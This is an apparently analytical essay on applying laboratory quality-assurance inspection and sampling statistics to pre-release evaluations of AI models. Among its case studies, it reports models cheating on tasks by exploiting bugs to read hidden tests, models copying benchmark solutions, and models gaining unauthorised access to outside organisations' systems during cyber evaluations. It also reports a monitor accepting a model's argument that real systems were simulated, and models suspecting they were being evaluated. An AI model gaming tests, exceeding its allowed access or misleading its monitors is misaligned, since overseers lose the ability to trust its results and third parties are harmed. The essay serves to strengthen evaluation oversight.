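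Unlike GLP guidance, the standard also has explicit rules for changing the amount of inspection. If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector moves to a stricter plan. She returns to the normal plan after five passes in a row. After ten passes she may use a lighter plan if there were few defects in total and production is steady. If five lots fail under the stricter plan, acceptance stops until the supplier has corrected the cause. A QA department could write similar rules for its process-based inspections, for instance doubling their frequency after two poor results in five.

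GLP auditors had reason to consider these plans once FDA allowed them to trace only a random sample of the results in each final report. FDA acknowledged that a long study can contain several hundred thousand observations, and it had in mind a "statistically based system" for choosing the sample. One questioner asked what level of accuracy would be acceptable, suggesting figures from 90% to 99.99%, but FDA had not set a level.

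A year later, Allen, Hirsch and Leidy published a paper in the *Drug Information Journal* that applied Military Standard 105D, the edition then in force, to these audits. The standard was a natural candidate, since the 1989 edition lists "data or records" among the things its plans can cover.

Sampling plans designed for lots are hard to apply to a final report, however. The Department of Defense intended its plans mainly for a continuing series of lots, so that a supplier whose quality declines will soon face stricter inspection. A regulator who relies on one report is like someone buying a single lot. For an isolated lot, the Department tells users to look up how often a plan would accept lots at different levels of quality.

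Suppose QA checks 80 figures in a long report and accepts the report if no more than two are wrong. A report with 1% of its figures wrong passes about 95% of the time, as intended. One with 3% wrong passes 57% of the time, and one with 5% wrong still passes 23% of the time. Passing reports with that many errors may be tolerable when the product is bolts, but less so when the study is used to set a safety limit.

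Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The military standard partly avoids this by separating critical, major and minor defects, which can have different limits. In a report, a misspelt reagent name is minor, but a tumour recorded in the wrong dose group could be critical. Accepting a report doesn't make its known errors acceptable, and WHO's *Quality management for chemical safety testing* (1992) advises QA to bring every error in the report to the study director's attention.

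WHO describes two ways to choose which data to check. Experienced QA staff can decide based on where errors usually occur, checking perhaps 10–20% of the records on the receipt of a test substance but 75–100% of the observations of animals. Alternatively, a statistician can design a random sample. If QA finds no errors in the sample, it assumes that the whole report is accurate. Otherwise, it checks more data. WHO warns that statistical plans can mislead because errors may not occur at random.

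A sample with no errors supports an estimate of a report's error rate, but it doesn't show that the whole report is free of errors. If QA checks 299 of 300,000 figures and finds no errors, up to about 1% of the report's figures, or 3,000, could still be wrong.

The two methods work well together. QA can check every figure the study's conclusion depends on, look closely at records that have caused problems before, and take a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can be used to estimate an error rate, and the estimate applies only to the records QA sampled from.

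The US military cancelled its standard in 1995 in favour of civilian ones, though Cook notes that these, including ISO 2859-1, descend from it. The OECD's 2022 guidance requires no particular sampling plan and sets no acceptable error rate, so a laboratory still has to answer the question that FDA left open in 1979.

### What is known about how well inspections work

The formulas need a value for *d*, the chance that an inspection finds a fault that is there. The GLP guidance doesn't give one, and no published study appears to compare how well study-based, process-based and facility-based inspections find faults, so the 50% in the examples above is an assumption.

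The closest figures come from government inspections. *MHRA GLP Inspection Metrics 2014* (Reed, 2016) reports 711 findings from 53 British inspections, about 13 per inspection. MHRA classified the findings by root cause. The study conduct category had the most major deficiencies, partly because MHRA puts every deficiency from its review of a study in that category. The classification does not show whether the laboratory's own QA had already found a fault, or which type of QA inspection could have found it.

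These figures also do not show how common faults are in general. Reed explains that when inspectors choose studies, they look for risk factors such as a study director with many studies, a new type of study, or a late report, so the studies they examine may have more faults than average.

A laboratory could compare the inspection types using its own records, but simply counting findings would be unfair. Study-based inspections may produce more findings per hour because QA sends them to new and difficult work. A facility-based inspection that found only a faulty balance may have prevented more harm than an inspection with more findings. A fairer comparison would use two types of inspection on the same work during the same period and include faults discovered only later.

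*d* is easier to estimate for record checks. Suppose two inspectors independently check the same records. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first inspector found 10 of the second's 15, so her chance of finding an error is about 67%. The second found 10 of the first's 20, or 50%. These rates imply about 30 errors in all, of which the inspectors found 25 between them.

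This estimate assumes that the two inspectors miss errors independently. In practice, both are likely to miss the same well-hidden errors, so the true number of errors is probably higher than estimated and the inspectors' detection rates lower.

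## Study, process and facility in frontier model evaluation

A company that tests an AI model before release carries out thousands of evaluation runs to support a few claims about what the model can or will do. To inspect this work as a GLP laboratory would, the company must first decide what counts as a study. That decision determines how many plans it has to write, how many reports QA has to check and which inspections support each claim.

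### What counts as a study

In frontier model evaluation, the most useful definition of a study is one evaluation question about one version of a model, tested under one plan. For example, a study might test whether a particular version can complete at least half of 400 programming tasks, given certain tools and ten attempts at each. Each of the 4,000 runs is an observation within the study, like one plate of bacteria in a mutation test.

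Treating each run as a study would require a separate plan, study director and report for every run, although a single run rarely answers the question. Treating the whole release as one study would make a single person responsible for tests of biology, hacking and honesty, and QA could claim to have inspected "the study" after looking at only one of those tests.

A version should mean the trained model together with its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Testing what the public can obtain requires using Fable, while testing the model's underlying ability requires removing the blocks. Developers also test variants they never release. For example, Anthropic's *System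 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of simulated influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training. Reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks before it acts, can vary within a study, as the dose does in a rat study.

Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint that a developer evaluates needs its own study, because a result for one may not hold for the next. To limit paperwork, the developer can write one general plan and a short supplement for each checkpoint, as GLP laboratories do for short tests. The definition fits less well if the question is how an ability changed during training. The developer could then compare several checkpoints in one study, but should not use their pooled result as evidence about the released version.

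If a bug in the harness cuts off some runs and the team repeats them, the reruns belong to the original study, because the question, version and plan are the same. The team should keep the old runs, record the deviation and repeat every run that the bug could have affected, whatever its score. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 400 tasks, and passes 200. If the team repeats only the 200 failures, the model will pass about 100 of them, and its score will rise from 50% to about 75% although the model has not improved. If the repair also changes the tools or information available to the model, the study director should amend the plan and report the new runs separately.

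One benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, may support several claims. Anthropic listed part of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, among the autonomy tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers also reported scores on this benchmark as a general measure of programming skill. Measuring autonomy and measuring programming skill are separate studies, but the company need not run the tasks twice. The second study can use the same runs if it has its own exclusion plan, threshold and report.

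Separating the claims helps because the same fault can affect them differently. If faulty tests reject correct solutions, the score will be too low, so a company that advertises it undersells its model, while a company that cites it as evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous understates a risk. The master schedule should therefore show which claims depend on each set of runs.

### Which inspection covers which work

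With these units, the parts of an evaluation divide among the three inspection types as follows:

| Type | Subject | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Study-based | Model and safeguard settings | The team tests last week's checkpoint |
| Study-based | Prompts and tools | The plan allows a web browser, but the model has none |
| Study-based | Exclusion of runs | The team discards crashed runs only when the scores are low |
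| Study-based | Comparison with a threshold | The team raises the threshold after seeing the score |
| Study-based | Final report | The report gives the wrong reasoning effort |
| Process-based | Launching runs | An operator restarts a batch with a shorter time limit |
| Process-based | Grading | A grader gives credit for confident but wrong answers |
| Process-based | Transcript review | Reviewers skip the longest transcripts |
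| Facility-based | Harness | The software loses part of a long conversation |
| Facility-based | Isolation | A test machine can reach the internet |
| Facility-based | Logging | The log omits failed commands |
| Facility-based | Access rights | Someone who trained the model can edit its scores |

Excluding runs is a critical phase because the person who decides which runs to discard may already know the scores. The settings are critical because no one can tell from a score alone which checkpoint produced it.

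Some subjects can move between types of inspection. A new grader, like any new technique, starts under study-based inspection. The harness is part of the facility, but its settings for one evaluation belong to that study. The test tasks are harder to classify because many studies share them, like a laboratory balance, but they also define the method. The tests that score a coding task are software, so the company could require validation before anyone uses them, as the OECD does for a laboratory's spreadsheet templates.

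An inspector has less need to be present during an AI evaluation than during work in an animal room, because she can read the whole run the next day if the harness logs every message and action. But she would see only what the harness recorded, so QA should inspect the logging before relying on transcripts.

### Flawed tests in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault in a program and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function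 name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used a different name.

All three inspection types could have missed this. A study-based inspector would have seen that the team used the right prompts and settings. A process-based inspector would have watched the grader run the tests exactly as written. A facility-based inspector who asked about validation would have been reassured to learn that OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it selected the 500.

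The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a random sample of 17 problems would have about a 95% chance of including one. Recognising the flaw is harder. An inspector would need to be a good programmer and to ask whether a correct solution could fail, not just whether the grader followed its instructions.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. An evaluation team could therefore follow its plan perfectly and still partly measure recall of training data.

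OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Because the engineers examined only flagged tasks, their count omits any broken ones among the other 445. Checking a random sample of those could have shown roughly how many the filter missed.

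Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict, and others were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. When a score is this high, QA could examine the successes as well as the failures.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes. Ordinary inspection is better suited to this kind of fault. If the histories were on the test machine, a facility-based inspector could have found them by searching it for the answers, and a process-based inspector could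 have noticed the copying in transcripts of successful runs.

### When the score depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some runs the model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

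The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range |

A study-based inspector could check whether METR chose its rule in advance and applied it to every run. A process-based inspector could test how well METR detects cheating, for instance by having two reviewers independently mark the same transcripts. A run with undetected cheating counts as a success and so lengthens the time horizon. A facility-based inspector might find the bugs that exposed the hidden tests.

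But inspection cannot show which row best describes the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do by solving the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for avoiding the task. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR published all three results and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. This is more useful to a reader than a single figure with a clean QA statement.

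### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Its best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort.

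OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. The official harness discarded the private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

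A facility-based inspector would have found nothing wrong with that harness, because it worked as its designers intended. ARC Prize uses a simple harness to compare models under the same conditions. OpenAI prefers settings that match its own products, and those settings also give its models higher scores. Each choice is reasonable for a different question, so the plan should state the question before the team chooses a harness.

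The choice of harness could affect a release decision. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on a test of a dangerous skill. A model with scores like Astra's would need them under one harness but not the other. To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the evaluation should normally use the most effective harness a capable user could obtain.

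Inspection is more useful when someone compares scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. A QA inspector who checked the harness behind each figure in a final report would catch the mismatch.

### A test environment with an open connection

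In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment gave them access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and traced the incidents to six of them.

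A facility-based inspector could have found this fault before the first run simply by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. A study-based inspector could have made the same check during set-up, by comparing the stated conditions with the real ones. Since a partner had built the environment, the inspection would have had to include that supplier.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would have been much less effective. A sample of 1,000 from the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, though other runs might also have shown signs of the open connection.

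Anthropic later found that the review's search had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and no other case of similar or greater severity was found. The list of transcripts has to be complete before anyone samples from it, as does a GLP laboratory's list of what is subject to inspection.

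### Following a plan and having a good one

The open connection was a failure of conformity, because the test conditions differed from what its designers had specified. The flawed coding tests were a failure of validity, because the score did not measure the ability readers thought it measured. GLP-style inspection is designed to find failures of conformity and may miss failures of validity.

Suppose a company's plan requires extra safeguards if a model passes at least 50% of 400 tasks. The model passes 180, or 45%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. Nobody has noticed that the tests for 80 of the tasks reject every correct solution. On the 320 sound tasks, the model's pass rate is 56%. QA could truthfully confirm that the team followed the plan and that the report reflects the raw data, yet the conclusion that the model fell below the threshold would be wrong.

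GLP laboratories have some protection from this problem because many of their methods come from the OECD's agreed Test Guidelines. QA can check a 90-day rat study without deciding whether 90 days is long enough. An AI company that designs its own test or adopts a public benchmark has to show in some other way that the test is valid.

QA can still ask whether the company has done that work. For example, the plan could require someone to:

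- explain what the score is meant to show;
- solve each task under the same conditions as the model;
- try correct solutions that differ from the reference;
- check whether the model has seen the answers in training.

An inspector can verify that these steps took place without judging the results. But experts reviewed SWE-bench Verified, and many flaws remained. Deciding whether a test is good enough requires subject experts who are free to reject it. A second evaluation with different tasks would provide stronger evidence than another inspection of the first.

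The model's own behaviour can also undermine validity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in ordinary use. Unlike a chemical, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, and following the plan carefully will not solve that.

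### Who checks evaluations now

AI companies already make some of these checks, although many of them would count as quality control or validation under GLP. OpenAI called its review of SWE-bench Pro a "quality assurance pipeline", but the review was meant to establish whether the tasks were sound. A GLP inspector would instead check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures in that review.

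Models do some of the transcript review. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked whether the model was refusing tasks or deliberately underperforming in dangerous-capability evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher followed up those it flagged. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a version trained only to be helpful. The check therefore tested a recurring process across several studies, but it gave less assurance about the final version than 1,000 transcripts from that version alone would have. To estimate how many problems the grader missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the transcripts it passed.

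Anthropic has since tested whether newer monitors would have caught its cybersecurity incidents. A live monitor that could block actions caught them reliably. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed an incident because it accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated. A reviewer that relies on the model's reasoning may repeat its mistake, so QA should also compare transcripts with independent evidence, such as network logs.

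Checks on test environments have become stricter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as a single layer of defence. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks partners that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable and monitor runs as they happen. The partner or Anthropic's staff carry out these checks, so a GLP-style programme would still need someone independent to confirm that they were done.

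At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An independent inspector could review a sample of dismissed warnings, just as GLP QA checks that every finding has received a response.

Anthropic's corrections to its published system cards also suggest a use for final report inspections. The company replaced a stated limit of one million tokens (units of text) with "an unlimited token budget" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after its release. It corrected a reasoning-effort setting and the model names on several figures in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. These errors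 differ greatly in importance, but QA could look for all of them by comparing the report with the run records before publication.

The outside organisations METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outside organisations that run their own tests are more like a second laboratory than a QA department. Their results can expose a poor test that internal QA would pass, but they do not show whether the developer ran its own evaluations correctly.

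Their independence also has limits. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is closer to an inspection, because the agreement for that work gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

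Evaluators who work inside a company could inspect evaluations in progress. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. Whether they could do the work of GLP QA would depend on their access to plans, raw logs and draft reports, and on whether they had taken part in the evaluations they inspected.

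## An inspection mix for the evaluations of one model release

Inspectors inside an AI company have limited working days before a release, and official guidance gives them little help in dividing that time. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called its practices preliminary and invited comments until March 2026. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover evaluations in which models use tools, although the network considers many of the practices relevant to them. The mix proposed here is therefore based on GLP reasoning and an invented example.

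### An invented release and three ways to inspect it

Suppose a company conducts 12 evaluations of a new model, each with 1,000 runs. Each evaluation has six critical phases: setting the model version and safeguards, setting the prompts and tools, launching the runs, excluding or repeating runs, grading, and comparing the result with a threshold. Four processes are common to all 12 evaluations: launching runs, grading, reviewing transcripts and calculating scores. The evaluations also share one harness and test environment.

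QA needs half a day to check a plan, two days to check a report, one day to inspect a critical phase, two days to inspect a process, and four days to inspect the facility, meaning the harness and environment. Every programme includes at least 34 days of work: six for the plans, 24 for the reports and four for the facility inspection.

| Programme | Plans, reports and facility | Critical phases | Processes | Total days |
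|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every critical phase | 34 | 72 | 0 | 106 |
| Processes only | 34 | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| Mix | 34 | 16 | 8 | 58 |

The mix covers all four processes, two phases in each of the four evaluations with the highest stakes, and one phase in each of the other eight. The stakes are highest where a wrong result could lead the company to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. Three inspectors could complete these inspections in about four weeks, compared with seven weeks for the programme that covers every phase. The OECD accepts this kind of combination in GLP laboratories.

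### Testing the programmes on three faults

The three programmes differ in which faults they find and how early:

| Fault | Every critical phase | Processes only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong safeguard settings in one evaluation | Found before the runs | Probably found late, if at all | Found before the runs if QA always inspects the settings |
| Grader error in 2% of all runs | Likely to be found with 13 graded runs from each evaluation | Likely to be found with 149 runs | Likely to be found with 149 runs |
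| Misconfigured shared environment | Found by the facility inspection, or at the next set-up | Found by the facility inspection if already present | Found by the facility inspection, or at the next set-up |

For the first fault, suppose one evaluation should measure the model's underlying hacking ability, but the team leaves the safeguards on. An inspector can find this before the runs begin by sending a request that the safeguards would block. If QA inspects only processes and watches a single launch, it has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the faulty evaluation. The report inspection may reveal the mistake later, but by then the team has used all 1,000 runs and the release may be days away.

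The mix covers 16 of the 72 critical phases. If QA chose those 16 at random, it would have only a 22% chance of inspecting the settings in the affected evaluation. If QA always inspects the settings first, it covers them in all 12 evaluations.

Transcripts can also reveal this fault. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 runs on hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's policy violation detector in 30%. If safeguards caused refusals in 10% of runs, reading 29 random transcripts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. But if the team turned off safeguards that the plan required, the transcripts might contain no refusals, so QA still has to test the settings directly.

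If a grader error affects 2% of runs, a random sample of 149 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. An inspector with two eight-hour days has about six minutes for each run, which is enough to compare a short answer with the correct one but not to read a long transcript. Many of the Institute's transcripts were as long as a novel. If the inspector recognises only half the errors she sees, she needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

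Errors are much harder to find if the grader makes them in 2% of the runs of only one evaluation and nobody knows which. The 12,000 runs then contain 20 errors, and the same formula gives a pooled sample of about 1,796 runs, or about 1,670 if no run is sampled twice. Dividing the sample equally between the evaluations hardly helps, since QA needs 138 runs from each, or 1,656 in all. QA could instead check 138 runs in each of the four highest-stakes evaluations. These 552 runs would take about seven days at six minutes per run, but QA would have to accept a lower chance of finding the fault if it is in one of the other evaluations.

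The third fault might be an environment that gives the model internet access when it should have none. All three programmes include a facility inspection, in which the inspector can try to reach an outside website. The programmes differ if someone changes the environment after that inspection. For example, if a technician opens a connection during the fifth evaluation, an inspector who tests the connection along with the settings will find it before the sixth. The processes-only programme has no scheduled time for this test. An automatic connection test before every batch of runs would help all three programmes and take very little effort.

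### How often graders are wrong

An error rate of 2% may be optimistic for a grader that is itself an AI model. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, uses GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 tasks. Human annotators made a sample of the same yes-or-no decisions without seeing the grader's verdicts. They reached a consensus on 278 decisions and agreed with the grader on 250 of them (89.9%). They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so about 6% of the passes and 20% of the fails were wrong. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) manually checked 150 randomly chosen AI assessments of customer-service agents and found 89.3% accurate.

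With error rates this high, a small sample will usually contain an error, so it is more important to estimate how far the errors change the result. Suppose a grader passes 450 of 1,000 runs. If *ShellBench*'s error rates applied, about 27 of those passes and 110 of the 550 fails would be wrong, and the true pass rate would be about 53%, not 45%. If the company required extra safeguards at 50%, it would have wrongly left them out.

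*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a grader's measured miss rate to correct the reported result, not just publish the rate beside it. This is sound advice if the rate comes from the same model's runs, but correcting with a rate measured on an older model can make the result less accurate.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared AI graders' verdicts with test results for 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks. The graders were more likely to accept a failed solution if it came from a more capable version. In eight of 60 comparisons between successive versions, the graders' verdicts indicated an upgrade that was not established by the test results. Correcting the new version's score with the graders' error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

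A correction can do harm. Suppose, for example, that a grader accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, but accepts 20% of the old model's wrong answers and 30% of the new model's. The old model answers 45% of questions correctly and the new one 50%, a real improvement of 5 points.

| | Old model | New model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Grader's score | 51.5% | 60% | 8.5 points |
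| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 45% | 57.1% | 12.1 points |

The correction subtracts the 20% rate of false acceptance and divides by 0.7, the difference between the 90% and 20% acceptance rates. This recovers the true score for the old model, but for the new model it subtracts too little, and the division then magnifies the remaining error.

Li's study did not assign models to graders at random, and it used the tests from SWE-bench Verified as its standard, although some of those tests reject correct solutions. Independent human review of the solutions is still pending. Despite these limits, QA has good reason to have people check a fresh sample of graded runs for every new model. Regrading the same runs would show whether the grader had changed, but not how it handles the new model's answers.

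### Using AI to review transcripts

Automated review lets QA search far more transcripts than people can read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested "scanners", which are AI models instructed to look for a particular fault. They used two models as scanners and compared the results with human judgements:

| Fault | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Found by at least one |
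|---|---|---|---|
| The model can obtain the answer without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| Tools do not work | 74% | 17% | 78% |
| The model can guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |

These figures are uncertain because the test contained few confirmed faults of each kind. The human reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The scanners still found real problems. For example, in one benchmark that asks models to rerun published research, some answers were already in the code or results files.

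Scanners also raise many false alarms. When looking for available answers, GPT-5.4 flagged about 16% of the transcripts without that fault. Suppose a scanner for grader errors performed equally well on the 12,000 runs. If 2% of the runs had an error, it would flag 168 of the 240 faulty runs and about 1,880 sound ones. Only 8% of the flags would be correct, but to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, an inspector would need to read 36 randomly chosen flagged runs, compared with 149 runs without the scanner. If the error affected only one unknown evaluation, she would need to read about 410 flagged runs instead of 1,796 runs.

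*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reviewing some unflagged runs as well. It also suggests hiding the scanner's verdicts from the reviewers, which would avoid the weakness in the study by Mohl and colleagues.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a fault rate of 5% in a benchmark takes about 75 clean transcripts if people review them, or 120 if a scanner does. They assume that people recognise 80% of faults and a scanner 50%. If the scanner recognised only 17%, the share of broken-tool faults that Claude Sonnet 4.6 found, the number would rise to about 350.

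Automated review is most useful for finding rare events. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. It searched its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and identified three runs in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had.

### What to inspect every time and what to sample

A phase needs its own inspection in every evaluation if a mistake there could affect only that evaluation, change its conclusion, and be hard to find or correct later. The model and safeguard settings meet all three conditions. The inspector can also compare the prompts and tools with the plan on the same visit.

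In the four highest-stakes evaluations, the second inspection should cover the exclusion of runs. The log may record which runs the team removed, but not whether the team had already seen their scores. QA can usually wait until the report inspection to check the comparison of the result with the threshold, because it already has a dated copy of the plan. Launching and grading belong in the process-based programme.

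This division assumes that the team has run similar evaluations before. If one of the eight lower-stakes evaluations is new, QA should inspect all six of its phases, which adds five days. A new high-stakes evaluation adds four days.

QA should inspect all four processes for each release, using runs from every evaluation and work by different operators. For grading, it should draw separate random samples of passes and fails, because their error rates can differ as much as they did in *ShellBench*. QA can also add runs that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took very few steps, runs that stopped close to a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. QA should leave these added runs out when it estimates error rates.

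### Changes that require another inspection

An inspection can become outdated within days, so the company should agree in advance which changes require another one:

| Change | What QA inspects again |
|---|---|
| New model or checkpoint | Settings in every evaluation the team repeats, and a fresh human-checked sample of graded runs |
| New safeguards | Settings in every evaluation that uses them |
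| New harness version or settings | The changed function, logging and isolation |
| New grader model, instructions or scoring rules | Grading, using runs from the current model |
| New scanner model or instructions | The scanner's results on runs that people have already labelled |
| New test environment or supplier | Isolation, before the next run |
| New or corrected tasks | The evidence that the tasks are sound, and the plan amendment |

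Launching runs and calculating scores can become routine enough for process-based inspection, even though every release brings a different model. An operator can start a batch in the same way for two models, just as a technician can dose rats in the same way with two chemicals. But grading and transcript review do not become routine. Li found that graders' errors changed with the model, and CAISI notes that new models may find new ways to cheat. QA should therefore examine these two processes on the new model's own runs, even if they worked well for the previous one.

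Frequent harness changes are a more practical difficulty. If the company changed the harness five times during testing, repeating the full four-day inspection each time would add 20 days. A half-day check of each change would add only two and a half. The inspector can pass saved model outputs through the old and new versions and compare how each version reads and stores them. Any difference must come from the software, because the outputs are the same. A model might also respond differently to the new harness, and saved outputs can't show this, so the team should make some new runs as well.

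QA can test a new grader in a similar way, by having the old and new versions grade the same runs and reading the runs where their verdicts differ. An AI grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, so QA should first grade the runs twice with the old version to see how often its verdicts change.

If the company changes the checkpoint late and repeats all 12 evaluations, QA has to check again the plan supplements, settings, exclusions and reports, and inspect grading and transcript review. This repeats 50 of the original 58 days of work. Repeating only the four highest-stakes evaluations would take 22 days, but the company would have no results from the other eight for the version it releases. It can save time by choosing the checkpoint before QA starts on the final reports.

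### Whether logs can replace presence

Relying on logs would remove little protection here, even though the OECD considers an inspector's physical presence essential in a laboratory. An inspector standing beside the operator would learn little about what the model is doing in 500 runs at once.

The inspector can test whether the log is complete by running a command that fails, attempting a forbidden connection and changing a setting, then checking whether the log recorded all three events. The log should show both the settings the operator requested and the settings in force.

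Transcripts can reveal undocumented faults in an environment. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and the others had not. Dubois and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers discovered only later that error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being evaluated.

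Some faults never appear in transcripts, such as an error in the software that calculates scores after a run. Logs can replace an inspector's presence for the runs themselves, but not for all the decisions people make about them outside the harness. For example, if a team discusses which crashed runs to exclude, the log may record only the final choice. In high-stakes evaluations, the inspector should attend that discussion or require the team to record its reasons before anyone sees the scores.

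### Checks that share the same fault

An AI reviewer may miss an AI grader's mistakes, especially if the two are similar. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a case study of an AI system for data analysis, acknowledges the same risk because its agent and one of its graders came from the same model family.

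Using different models helps, but not always as much as their separate results suggest. In the tests by Mohl and colleagues, the two scanners found 70% and 42% of cases in which answers were available. Together they found 75%, compared with the roughly 83% we would expect if their misses were independent. For broken tools, the combined result was almost exactly what we would expect if the misses were independent. These comparisons are only suggestive because there were so few confirmed faults. They also leave out any fault that both scanners and the human reviewers missed.

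Evidence that does not depend on a model's judgement is more useful. QA can compare a transcript with network records, the final state of a database or a list of permitted actions. *Beyond Task Completion* checked two types of error this way, by comparing the actions each agent took with those the task required. The comparison confirmed more than 89% of the AI grader's findings for both types.

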